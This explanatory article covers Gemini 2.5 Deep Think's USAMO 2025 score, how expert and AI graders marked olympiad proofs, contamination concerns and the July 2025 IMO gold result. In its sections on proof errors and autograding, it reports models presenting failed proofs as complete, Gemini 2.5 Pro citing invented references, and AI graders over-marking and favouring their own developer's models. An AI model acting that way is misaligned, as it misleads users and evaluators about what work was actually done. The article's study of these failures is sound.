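# Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: the USAMO 2025 score, the IMO gold medal and the August 2025 release

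## The USAMO and how AI proofs on it were graded in spring 2025

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a reasoning mode for Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model explores several lines of thought in parallel, and for longer than usual, before it answers. Google previewed the mode in May 2025 and reported a score of 49.4% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). In July an advanced version reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school students, and on 1 August Google released a faster variant to subscribers. This section explains what the USAMO asks for and how other AI models did on it that spring under outside graders.

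### The exam

The USAMO is the final round of a yearly contest series that the Mathematical Association of America runs for high-school students. Like the IMO, it has three problems on each of two consecutive days and allows four and a half hours a day. Each problem requires a written proof, which graders mark from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42. The percentages quoted for AI models are points divided by 42. One complete proof is worth 16.7%, and 50% could mean three perfect solutions or partial credit on all six.

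*Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad*, by Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, gives the marks of the 308 students who sat the exam on 19 and 20 March 2025. Its counts give a mean of about 14.5 points, or 34%, if problems not handed in are scored as zero. The students had qualified through the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult three-hour exam with fifteen questions that asks only for a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer to each.

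A computer can mark an AIME paper by comparing numbers, so a lucky guess or a pattern spotted in a few examples earns the same credit as a full argument. AI models were already very good at this kind of contest. On the 2025 AIME, according to *MathArena* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 91.7%, the larger o3 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5%, all above the 84.4% scored by the top 1% of human entrants.

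Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO shows why such skill need not carry over. The task is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, there is an N such that for every odd n greater than N, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than d. Take k = 3 and d = 1. For n = 7, the base is 14 and 7^3 = 343 has the digits 1, 10, 7, so the first digit is too small. The digits are 2, 4, 9 for n = 9, then 2, 16, 11 for n = 11, and 3, 6, 13 for n = 13. The claim seems to hold from 9 onward, and if the question had been "from which odd n does it hold?", the answer 9 would earn full marks. But these checks cover only one value of k, one value of d and three values of n, while the proof must cover every k and d, and every odd n greater than N.

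The general argument in *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) starts with the last m base-2n digits of n^k, for any m up to k. These digits form the remainder when n^k is divided by (2n)^m. Since n^m divides both n^k and (2n)^m, it also divides the remainder. The remainder is not zero, because n^k is odd and (2n)^m is even, so it is at least n^m. Dividing the remainder by (2n)^(m−1) and rounding down gives the m-th digit from the right, which is therefore at least n/2^(m−1), rounded down. Once n reaches (d + 1) × 2^(k−1), every digit is at least d + 1.

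The listed examples don't suggest the divisibility step, and the marks are given for steps like it. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), the study that had experts mark AI answers to this exam, gave one point for a general formula for each digit, three for rewriting that formula in a form that can be bounded, two for the bound, and one for choosing N and showing that n^k has at most k digits. Working through examples earns none of these points. The problem was still one of the easier ones for people. Of the 308 students, 161 earned full marks on it, though 97 earned one point or none.

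### How MathArena graded the models

*Proof or Bluff?* came out of MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University in Bulgaria. The project tests AI models on mathematics competitions as soon as they take place to limit contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. When a test is contaminated, a high score may reflect recall rather than reasoning. *MathArena* measured contamination by comparing model scores on the 2024 AIME, which had long been online, with scores on the 2025 edition, using human results to correct for difficulty. Most models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 exam than expected, and QwQ-32B-Preview did nearly 60% better. Even a new exam can be affected, since eight of the thirty 2025 AIME problems closely resembled problems already online.

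The team gave the models the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release. In the prompt, they told the models that human judges would grade the answer, asked for every step of the proof, and added that stating the result alone would not be enough. Each model made four separate attempts at each problem, 24 solutions in all. Its score is the average over the four attempts, which estimates what a single attempt would score on average (pass@1).

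The team removed the models' preliminary reasoning from the solutions, then anonymised the solutions and converted them to PDF files for four judges. Each judge had been a member of a national IMO team or a finalist in their country's selection. The judges first practised on three problems from the 2024 exam. Two judges then marked each problem independently, as at the IMO, and each judge marked three problems. The organisers do not publish a marking scheme, so Petrov and colleagues built their own from solutions posted on community forums, mainly Art of Problem Solving, after checking that those solutions were correct. The scheme gave partial credit for real progress, and judges could also award points for sound approaches that the scheme did not cover.

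The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, which joined after the first round of grading, so their solutions were not fully anonymous to the judges. This makes the score that readers would later compare with Google's 49.4% less reliable, but probably only slightly, since two judges with a fixed scheme would have had to err badly to produce a gap of the size they found.

### The scores

The first report, in late March, covered six models: o3-mini and o1-pro from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None scored above 5%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 2.0 of 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon after, scored 10.3 points (about 24%). OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini followed, with 9.1 points (22%) and 8.0 points (19%).

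Those totals came mostly from a few problems, as the table below shows. The model columns give average marks out of 7 from *MathArena*, whose totals differ by 0.1 or 0.2 from the study's latest figures. The student column comes from Bajnok and colleagues.

| Problem | Students with full marks (of 308) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Digits in base 2n | 161 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
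| 2. Roots of a polynomial | 44 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3. Game with cities and roads | 18 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4. Triangle geometry | 196 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 5. Sums of binomial powers | 74 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 6. Dividing cupcakes | 7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two that most students solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the student average of about 4.5 points on Problem 1. It earned no points in four attempts at Problem 5, which 74 students solved completely. Six of its 24 solutions earned at least 6 points. The median student scored 15 points in total, well above any of these models.

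The test has only six problems, too few to rank most of the models reliably. By the project's own statistics, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 can be placed in the top three with 95% confidence, and the bottom seven of the ten models are indistinguishable from one another.

The six models in the first report were released before the exam, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini were not. The Gemini version that the judges marked has 25 March in its name, five days after the exam ended. That left little time for the solutions to enter its training data, but MathArena was designed to rule this out, and it cannot strictly do so for models released after an exam. The risk grows with each later model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the project's account of its second year, therefore gives "just below 5%" as the best result of any model released before the exam. An updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6 points, or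 30%, but it came out on 28 May, when solutions had been public for two months. GPT-5.5 later scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO.

### What was wrong with the proofs

The judges recorded the first error in each solution. The most common kind was faulty logic, often a step with no justification. In its solutions, o3-mini repeatedly called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. On Problem 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a claim for one index and then used it for all of them. Other solutions took an approach that could not work. On Problem 3, most models argued that Bob wins the game, when Alice has a winning strategy. A model would often try the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Routine algebra was generally correct.

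Different models often generalised from small cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried Problem 2 on a polynomial with the roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, found that the claim held, and concluded that it held for every polynomial. Petrov and colleagues attribute some of the models' odd behaviour to training on questions with a single checkable answer. In one solution to Problem 5, QwQ-32B correctly derived that all even numbers work, but gave 2 as the final answer because it treated the problem as requiring one boxed number.

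Inventing references was a failing particular to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was worst where the model was furthest from a solution. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 relied on supposedly published results that the judges could not find, including one from a paper with an emoji in its title.

The models presented every failed proof as a finished one, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus treats this as the main finding and as more troubling than the low marks. The essay also answers the economist Kevin Bryan's objection that better prompts would have produced better proofs. Marcus and Davis grant that prompting can help, but reply that anyone who claims this has to show it, and that no prompt was known to make a model admit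 it had not solved a problem. The MathArena prompt had already asked for complete and careful proofs. Stronger prompting might well have raised the scores somewhat, but the March results don't show by how much.

### Can an AI model do the grading?

Expert marking is slow and expensive, which makes it tempting to use an autograder, a language model that marks in place of a person. Petrov and colleagues tested two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same solutions, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and a worked example of grading. Both gave far too many points. The human judges had given o3-mini's proofs an average total of 0.9 points, while o3-mini itself gave them 19.5, about 22 times as many. The autograders also distorted the ranking of the models. For example, o3-mini gave QwQ-32B 23.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human judges, which put that model ahead of Gemini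 2.5 Pro.

A further test checked whether graders favoured OpenAI models. It compared how much a grader over-marked those models' solutions with how much it over-marked the rest, then shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured OpenAI's models. Any USAMO percentage therefore depends on who or what marked the proofs, including any from Google's own later grading of the same exam.

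Autograders have improved since, though how much depends on the task. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a panel of three models and had people review every solution afterwards. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports almost no difference between the marks before and after review. Individual graders were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 66.1% and its own 85.7%, while the reviewed scores were 47.0% and 74.4%. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) asked AI judges only for a pass or a fail, with 6 points or more counting as a pass. Given a reference solution, the better judges agreed with human experts on 84% to 88% of 200 olympiad proofs, but a judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, even when three models had to agree on a pass, people had failed about one in seven of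 the accepted proofs.

The most direct evidence on this exam comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026). The study planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, each designed to cost a particular number of points, and two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and that weights large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. All 14 models in the main comparison scored below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, when given the marking scheme and a reference solution. Without those aids, the best model scored 0.53.

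Most of the errors were on the generous side. With MathArena's grading prompt and a majority vote over 16 runs, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 2.15 points too many per solution, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 too many and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few. Ospanov and colleagues reduced the over-marking by having a model argue for each possible mark and then repeatedly judge those arguments. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's excess to 0.34 points and raised its agreement from 0.45 to 0.63.

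These figures look much worse than MathArena's for 2026, probably in good part because a nearly correct proof with a deliberately hidden flaw is harder to mark than a typical model's answer. MathArena's reviewers also saw the solutions after the AI graders had marked them, which may have drawn their marks closer to the AI graders'. Still, if Gemini 3 Pro's excess of 1.38 points per problem held across a whole exam, it would add about 8 points to the total, or 20 percentage points, which is nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in spring 2025.

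## The 49.4% score announced at Google I/O in May 2025

On 20 May 2025, at its developer conference I/O, Google presented the first public results of Deep Think, then an experimental mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro (the "May preview"). A chart with four bars showed the USAMO scores. *Gemini deep think* (2026), a summary of a video by Sam Witteveen, lists them as 49.4% for Deep Think, 34.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without it, and 21.7% and 19.1% for two OpenAI models. The summary garbles the names of the OpenAI models, which were o3 and o4-mini. Google's blog post for the event, *Gemini 2.5*, gave no figure for the USAMO and mentioned only "an impressive score". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used almost the same words on stage, according to iPhone in Canada's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Gets DeepThink, Google’s Most Advanced AI Yet* (2025).

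The chart also covered two other benchmarks. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) gives 80.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming tasks, and 84.0% on MMMU, which tests reasoning about images and text together. Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) reported that Deep Think beat the plain model and o3 on both. Only the USAMO score depended on someone's judgement of a proof, since a computer can mark the other two tests by running the submitted programs or comparing answers with a key.

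Hardly anyone outside Google could check the score, because the company offered Deep Think only to "trusted testers" through its API. Google wanted more time for safety evaluations and outside advice. The model family's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), dates the start of this testing to June and lists "advanced users" among the testers.

### What Google disclosed about how it works

Jack Rae, the technical lead for "thinking" in Gemini, gave the fullest early explanation in *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, a talk at a developer conference soon after I/O. He said that an ordinary language model uses a fixed amount of computation between reading a question and starting its answer. A thinking model first writes intermediate text, which can run to tens of thousands of steps, and determines when to stop. Google trains this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many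 tasks and receives a reward when it solves one correctly. Through this training, Gemini learned to propose an idea, test it, reject it and try another.

Deep Think adds much longer chains of thought and runs several in parallel, which Rae says "can integrate with each other". The user submits a hard problem and comes back later for the answer. The *Gemini 2.5* report says the model produces multiple hypotheses and critiques them before it answers. Google's August release post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, adds that it can revise or combine ideas along the way.

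That last detail separates Deep Think from the simplest use of parallel computation, in which a model writes many independent solutions and some rule picks one. Deep Think can apparently use a good idea from one draft to improve another, which the simpler procedure cannot do, though Google did not explain how. Nor did it say how many lines of reasoning ran in parallel, how Deep Think chose among them or how much computation it used. A press report from I/O, *‘Deep Think’ boosts the performance of Google’s flagship Google Gemini AI model*, called the company "vague on the inner workings" and could only guess that Deep Think resembled OpenAI's o1-pro. Two months later, Marcus pointed out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that there was still no published technical description.

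It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the parallel method and how much from longer thinking or extra training. Rae showed a graph of reasoning scores rising with the computation spent per problem, but its points are successive Gemini releases, which also differ in other ways. AI Engineer, which organised the conference, cautions that the graph is not a controlled test of computation alone.

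### The extra problem

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote shortly before the July IMO that Google had announced a Deep Think solution to Problem 2 of the USAMO. The models that MathArena had tested could solve only Problems 1 and 4. Problem 2 rates 30 on a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and the hardest IMO problems rate 50. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes a rating of 30 as "medium-hard".

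The problem in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 USAMO Problems* concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

A standard proof is by contradiction. Suppose all the roots are real, and let Q be the polynomial with just k + 1 of them as its roots. Anything that divides Q also divides P, so the condition on divisors still holds. Removing one root from Q leaves a divisor of degree k, and there are k + 1 ways to do so. Each of these divisors must lack some power of x. The missing power can't be the highest, and it can't be the constant term, because no root is zero. That leaves k − 1 powers for k + 1 divisors, so two of the divisors lack the same power, say x^m.

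Suppose those two divisors are (x − r)R and (x − s)R, where R is Q with the factors (x − r) and (x − s) removed. Their difference is (s − r)R, so R has no x^m term either. The coefficient of x^m in (x − r)R is R's coefficient of x^(m−1) minus r times its coefficient of x^m. R's coefficient of x^(m−1) must therefore also be zero, so R lacks two neighbouring powers, x^m and x^(m−1).

No polynomial with distinct, nonzero real roots can do that. By Rolle's theorem, a polynomial's derivative has a root between any two of the polynomial's roots, so the derivatives of R also have only distinct real roots. But because of R's two missing powers, its (m − 1)th derivative has no constant term and no x term. That derivative is therefore divisible by x², so 0 is a repeated root, which is a contradiction. Newton's inequalities, which relate neighbouring coefficients of polynomials with only real roots,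 give another way to finish the proof.

Rae's talk included an animation of Deep Think working on a USAMO algebra problem, very probably this one. The model starts a proof by contradiction, explores one approach based on Rolle's theorem and another based on Newton's inequalities, and combines them into a correct proof. Rae cautioned that "there is not that much you can take away from this video".

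Other models had trouble with the first step, the reduction to k + 1 roots. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a Lemmata blog post by the writer of the Epoch articles, describes sampling Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini dozens of times without seeing this step once. Asking the models to list useful observations about the problem didn't help, yet o4-mini could correctly explain why the step works when asked about it directly. The post tentatively suggests that the models had trained on questions with short answers, where this kind of step seldom comes up.

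This makes the solution better evidence of a real gain than the total score, since more luck on the easy problems would not have produced it. The size of the gain is less clear. Epoch AI later argued that o3-mini had already shown most of the necessary ability in March and that Deep Think only realised this potential. That is hard to reconcile with dozens of failures at the first step, unless the missing ability was small but difficult to acquire. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that Google had trained Deep Think partly on data from AlphaProof, its system for writing computer-checkable proofs. If so, some of the gain came from the training data rather than from parallel thinking.

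### Who graded the proofs?

No source names the graders. Google's announcement and Rae's talk also omit the number of attempts the model had and the marking scheme. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists the materials for Gemini 2.5 and Deep Think among those in which AI companies used MathArena, which could refer to its problems, its scores for rival models or its judges.

The numbers themselves offer some clues. The table converts Google's percentages into points and sets them beside MathArena's totals from the spring.

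| Model | Google's chart | Points out of 42 | MathArena's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, May preview | 49.4% | 20.75 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5% | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 21.7% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 19.1% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The 49.4% score must be an average, because a single set of six solutions marked once in whole points could score 47.6% (20 points out of 42) or 50% (21 points), but nothing in between. If every problem received the same number of whole-point marks, and that number was ten or fewer, it must have been four or eight. Four marks could come from four attempts with one judge or two attempts with two judges. Eight could come from four attempts with two judges, which is how MathArena worked.

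The OpenAI bars almost certainly came from MathArena. A small rounding error also suggests this. A score of 8 out of 42 is 19.048%, which rounds to 19.0%, but rounding it first to 19.05% and then to one decimal place gives 19.1%.

These inferences from rounded numbers suggest that Google followed MathArena's format, so that the 49.4% estimates the average score of a single attempt (pass@1). They don't show who graded Deep Think. A score of 20.75 could have come from MathArena's judges, experts hired by Google or an autograder. An autograder would matter most, because the ones Petrov and colleagues tested had been generous. If Google's graders were more lenient than MathArena's, the scores on the chart weren't directly comparable.

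The score also fits Epoch's account of which problems Deep Think could solve. An average of 20.75 points over four attempts adds up to 83, and complete solutions to Problems 1, 2 and 4 on every attempt would earn 84. But Google published no marks by problem, and the same total could come from an occasional failure on Problem 2 and some partial credit elsewhere.

### Two scores for the same model

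Google reported a score of 34.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without Deep Think, about ten percentage points higher than MathArena's. In the talk, Rae placed this model at about the 50th percentile of human participants and Deep Think at the 65th. Rae evidently used Google's figure, since the median student scored 15 points, close to the 14.5 points that 34.5% represents.

The two scores probably differ partly because they come from different versions of the model. MathArena's judges had marked the 25 March version, and Google released an update in early May. Neowin noted that Google announced no further update to the plain model at I/O, so the chart presumably showed the May version's score. However, Google presented that update as an improvement for building web apps and did not claim any gain in mathematics.

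Chance could account for much of the rest. In MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged 6.5 points on Problem 1 and 3.5 on Problem 4, where about half of its attempts succeeded. Four successes in a row on Problem 4 would have raised its total to nearly 14 points. With even odds on each attempt, the chance of that is 1 in 16. Luck on these two easy problems could not explain the whole difference, because full marks on both come to 14.0 points and Google reported 14.5. At least half a point had to come from the other four problems, on which the March version had earned almost nothing.

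The four-point difference alone is weak evidence of lenient grading, because a somewhat better model and a somewhat lucky run are enough to explain it. More lenient grading would produce the same pattern, though, and nobody can rule it out without the solutions.

Deep Think's 49.4% was about twice the 24% that MathArena had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap of 25 percentage points. Deep Think beat Google's own baseline for that model by only 15 percentage points, or 6.25 points on the exam, a little less than one complete problem. The other ten percentage points are the difference between Google's and MathArena's scores for the plain model, so they can't be credited to Deep Think.

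The 15-point gain was also not measured with equal computation, because Deep Think uses far more on each attempt. Choosing among many ordinary drafts can raise scores too. On the IMO problems in July, MathArena had publicly available models write 32 solutions and choose one in knockout rounds, which Epoch AI reports improved their results significantly. Google published no such test of plain Gemini 2.5 Pro on the USAMO, so there is no way to tell how much the same computation would have raised its score without Deep Think.

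### Could the model have seen the solutions?

Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, two months before the exam. The problems were therefore probably not in its main training data, the huge collection of text used in the first stage of training. But companies train models further after that stage, using reinforcement learning and selected examples, and a knowledge cutoff may not cover this later material. Chen's solutions to all six problems were online by 27 March, nearly eight weeks before I/O.

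A cutoff also doesn't prevent developers from testing experimental versions on a known exam and keeping the ones that do well. This selection would somewhat inflate the final score even if the model never saw a solution. Google did not say whether it had used the USAMO this way while developing Deep Think.

The score is some evidence against simple memorisation. A model that had learned the published solutions to all six problems would probably have earned more than about half the points. Marks for each problem would allow a better check, for instance by showing whether Deep Think did unexpectedly well on Problem 6, the hardest for students.

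### How soon other models passed it

Within a year, 49.4% was an ordinary result. In December 2025, the open model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, in a system built for writing proofs, scored 86% on the Putnam, the main mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, this score would have placed it among the top three human participants.

The next USAMO took place in March 2026, and MathArena published these human-reviewed scores:

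| Model | USAMO 2026 | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 41.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 19.75 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 18.75 |

The problems differ from those of 2025, so the percentages are only roughly comparable with Deep Think's. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro also came out in April, after the exam. Even so, the best scores were nearly perfect, and Kimi K2.6, an open model, did about as well as Deep Think had ten months earlier.

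The writing had improved too. The human judges consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with clear sections and lemmas. Some open models still wrote proofs that were hard to read. Qwen3.5-397B left out important details, and GLM 5 buried the argument in long paragraphs.

LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* leaderboard has only one entry, another Chinese model, MiniMax M3, which scored 36 points, or 85.7%. Two AI judges mark each proof against a human-written scheme, and the lower mark counts. This guards against one overgenerous judge, but not against an error that both judges miss.

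## The July 2025 IMO gold medal and its link to the USAMO score

Two months after I/O, Google tried an advanced version of Deep Think (the "IMO-gold model") on the new problems of the 2025 IMO. It solved five of the six perfectly and scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart announced the result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

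In 2024, two specialised Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the computation took two to three days. The IMO-gold model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours per session. It used no external tools, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. The drawback of the new method is that someone has to read and judge the proofs, whereas Lean accepts only correct ones.

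### What the IMO certified

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. Evan Chen, who helped mark Problem 3 in 2025, explains it in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators write a marking scheme before the exam and read the scripts. They then meet each country's team leader, who makes the best honest case for the students, and the two sides agree on a score.

Luong and Lockhart write that coordinators graded and certified Google's results "using the same criteria as for student solutions". The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. According to a note at the end of Google's announcement, the IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. In Scientific American's *AI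 Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the amount of computation, rule out human involvement or say whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Riehl adds that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which she compares to a group of students handing in only their best paper. Epoch AI notes that the model had a single submission per problem, but Deep Think's parallel method may have produced several drafts for each submission.

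Some of the people who marked the students' papers objected to the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer grader, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from going through the full process. Another grader, in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, described company representatives at the closing party asking coordinators to mark solutions on their laptops. Neither post names the company. Joseph Myers had anticipated the problem in June on a forum for Lean users (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He wrote that because the marking schemes are not public, developers who wanted a proper assessment should already have been arranging for coordinators to mark their scripts after the students'.

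These objections cast more doubt on the procedure than on the score. Google published the proofs, and a complete proof is much easier to mark consistently than a partial one. A commenter under the second post read the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought all three would most likely earn full marks.

OpenAI reported the same score on the same five problems two days before Google, but it had not entered the competition (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said in a statement quoted by SpaceDaily that three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently. Jackson (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* that the three agreed unanimously on the scores, and that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that they had not used the IMO's official guidelines. Gold required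 35 points, so losing one point would have meant silver. OpenAI also published its proofs, so its result is credible, but it chose its own judges.

A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models officially took part in the 2026 IMO. Official graders marked all its proofs and gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports the text the system generated and the computing time it used for each problem, neither of which Google had disclosed in 2025.

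### How the model differed from the May preview

In May, Google said Deep Think was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in July it mentioned only an "advanced version" of Gemini, as 9to5Google noticed. The base model may therefore have changed too. Luong and Lockhart describe further training with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. According to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Luong said this data included better "long answer" solutions. Such training addresses the weakness the spring tests exposed in models trained on short-answer questions.

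Google also gave the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions and included general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. The announcement does not list the contents of the collection or explain how the model used it. According to The Decoder, the model also had more thinking time.

Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told The Decoder that a Deep Think system without IMO material or special instructions could reach the same score. If so, the material and instructions mattered little, and the score came mostly from the extra training and thinking time. But the IMO confirmed only the submitted answers, so Google is the only source for this second result.

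Some of Deep Think's training data came from AlphaProof, which used the older, formal approach, according to a Google representative cited in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a review that Google commissioned. This confirmed Epoch AI's earlier suspicion. Such data is attractive because Lean guarantees its correctness without human graders. Google has not said how much of this data it used or which versions of Deep Think were trained on it.

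### The USAMO problems in Google's own benchmark

A later paper from the same team, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), connects the IMO-gold model directly to the USAMO. It describes IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems that the team says played a "crucial role" in reaching the gold-medal standard. Half of the problems are basic, and the 30 advanced ones make up five complete IMO-style exams. Three of these exams consist of new problems written by IMO medallists, a fourth consists of altered problems from the 2024 IMO, and the fifth is the unaltered 2025 USAMO.

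During its IMO project, Google tested 170 internal systems on the advanced set, which includes the 2025 USAMO. Google therefore used that exam to guide the model's development, and choosing among so many versions may have inflated the model's USAMO score. The 35 points at the 2025 IMO are free of this bias because those problems did not yet exist.

Human experts marked the proofs. The suggested marks were 7 for a correct solution, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 otherwise, but the experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7. Each of the 14 public models produced one solution to each of the 60 problems, for a total of 840, whereas MathArena had averaged the scores from four attempts.

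The table compares the IMO-gold model with the faster variant Google released in August (the "August version") and several other models. The points are the USAMO percentages converted to the 42-point scale.

| Model | USAMO 2025 | Points out of 42 | 18 new problems | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (heavy) | 76.2% | 32 | 11.1% | 65.1 |
| IMO-gold model | 69.0% | 29 | 61.1% | 7.9 |
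| August version | 52.4% | 22 | 31.7% | 20.7 |
| o3 | 52.4% | 22 | 15.1% | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 14 | 15.9% | 17.4 |
| o4-mini | 23.8% | 10 | 8.7% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.0% | 8 | 15.9% | 3.1 |

Luong and colleagues interpret the large differences as a sign of possible overfitting, meaning that a model does well on particular problems without having the general skill. Contamination is one possible cause. Grok 4 (heavy), xAI's most powerful model at the time, is the clearest case. Its score on the new problems includes three zeros for problems where it failed to respond, but even full marks on all three would have raised that score only to 27.8%.

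The smaller differences are weaker evidence of contamination. Two of the USAMO problems were fairly easy, and full marks on those alone give 14 points, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's total. A gap of 15 to 20 percentage points could thus arise from the new problems being harder, without contamination. That would account for the gaps of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and nearly all of the August version's gap. A late release date also does not guarantee a high score. GPT-5 came out in August, months after the solutions, and earned only 8 points.

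The IMO-gold model scored similarly on old and new problems, so memorised USAMO solutions are unlikely to account for much of its 69.0%. A selection effect is still possible, because Google also used the new problems in development. The groups behind the benchmark and the model also overlapped. Google's July announcement thanks Insuk Seo and several other benchmark co-authors, among others, for "providing data and evaluations". Even so, selection alone is unlikely to explain a lead as large as the model's on the new problems, where it scored 61.1% and plain Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.9%.

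### One exam, two sets of graders

The same paper shows how much USAMO scores can vary between tests. OpenAI's o3 earned 22 points (52.4%) in the paper's test but only 9.1 points (21.7%) in MathArena's. Contamination can't explain the change, since Google's team used the 16 April version of o3 that OpenAI had released that spring. Luck on the two easy problems can't fully explain it either, since at least 8 of the 22 points had to come from the other four problems, on which o3 had averaged less than one point in total in MathArena's test.

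Other models' scores did not all shift in the same direction, as they might if Google's graders were simply more generous. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 10.3 points with MathArena to 14, and o4-mini rose from 8.0 to 10, but the updated DeepSeek-R1 fell from 12.6 to zero. Scoring one attempt per problem probably explains part of this variation, and different marking schemes may explain some of the rest.

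The May preview's 49.4%, the August version's 52.4% and the IMO-gold model's 69.0% are not reliably comparable, even though all three scores are for the same six problems. The May score was an average, whereas the later two apparently come from single attempts. The comparison with o3 also changes. Deep Think had more than twice o3's score on Google's chart in May, but on IMO-ProofBench the August version and o3 are level on the USAMO problems and differ only on the new ones.

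### Was the gold medal predictable from the May score?

Epoch AI argued in August that the gold medal revealed little about new AI capabilities. On Chen's difficulty scale, the first five problems rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth rated 50. Deep Think's May preview had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, higher than any of the first five, while the sixth was far beyond any system. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or lower.

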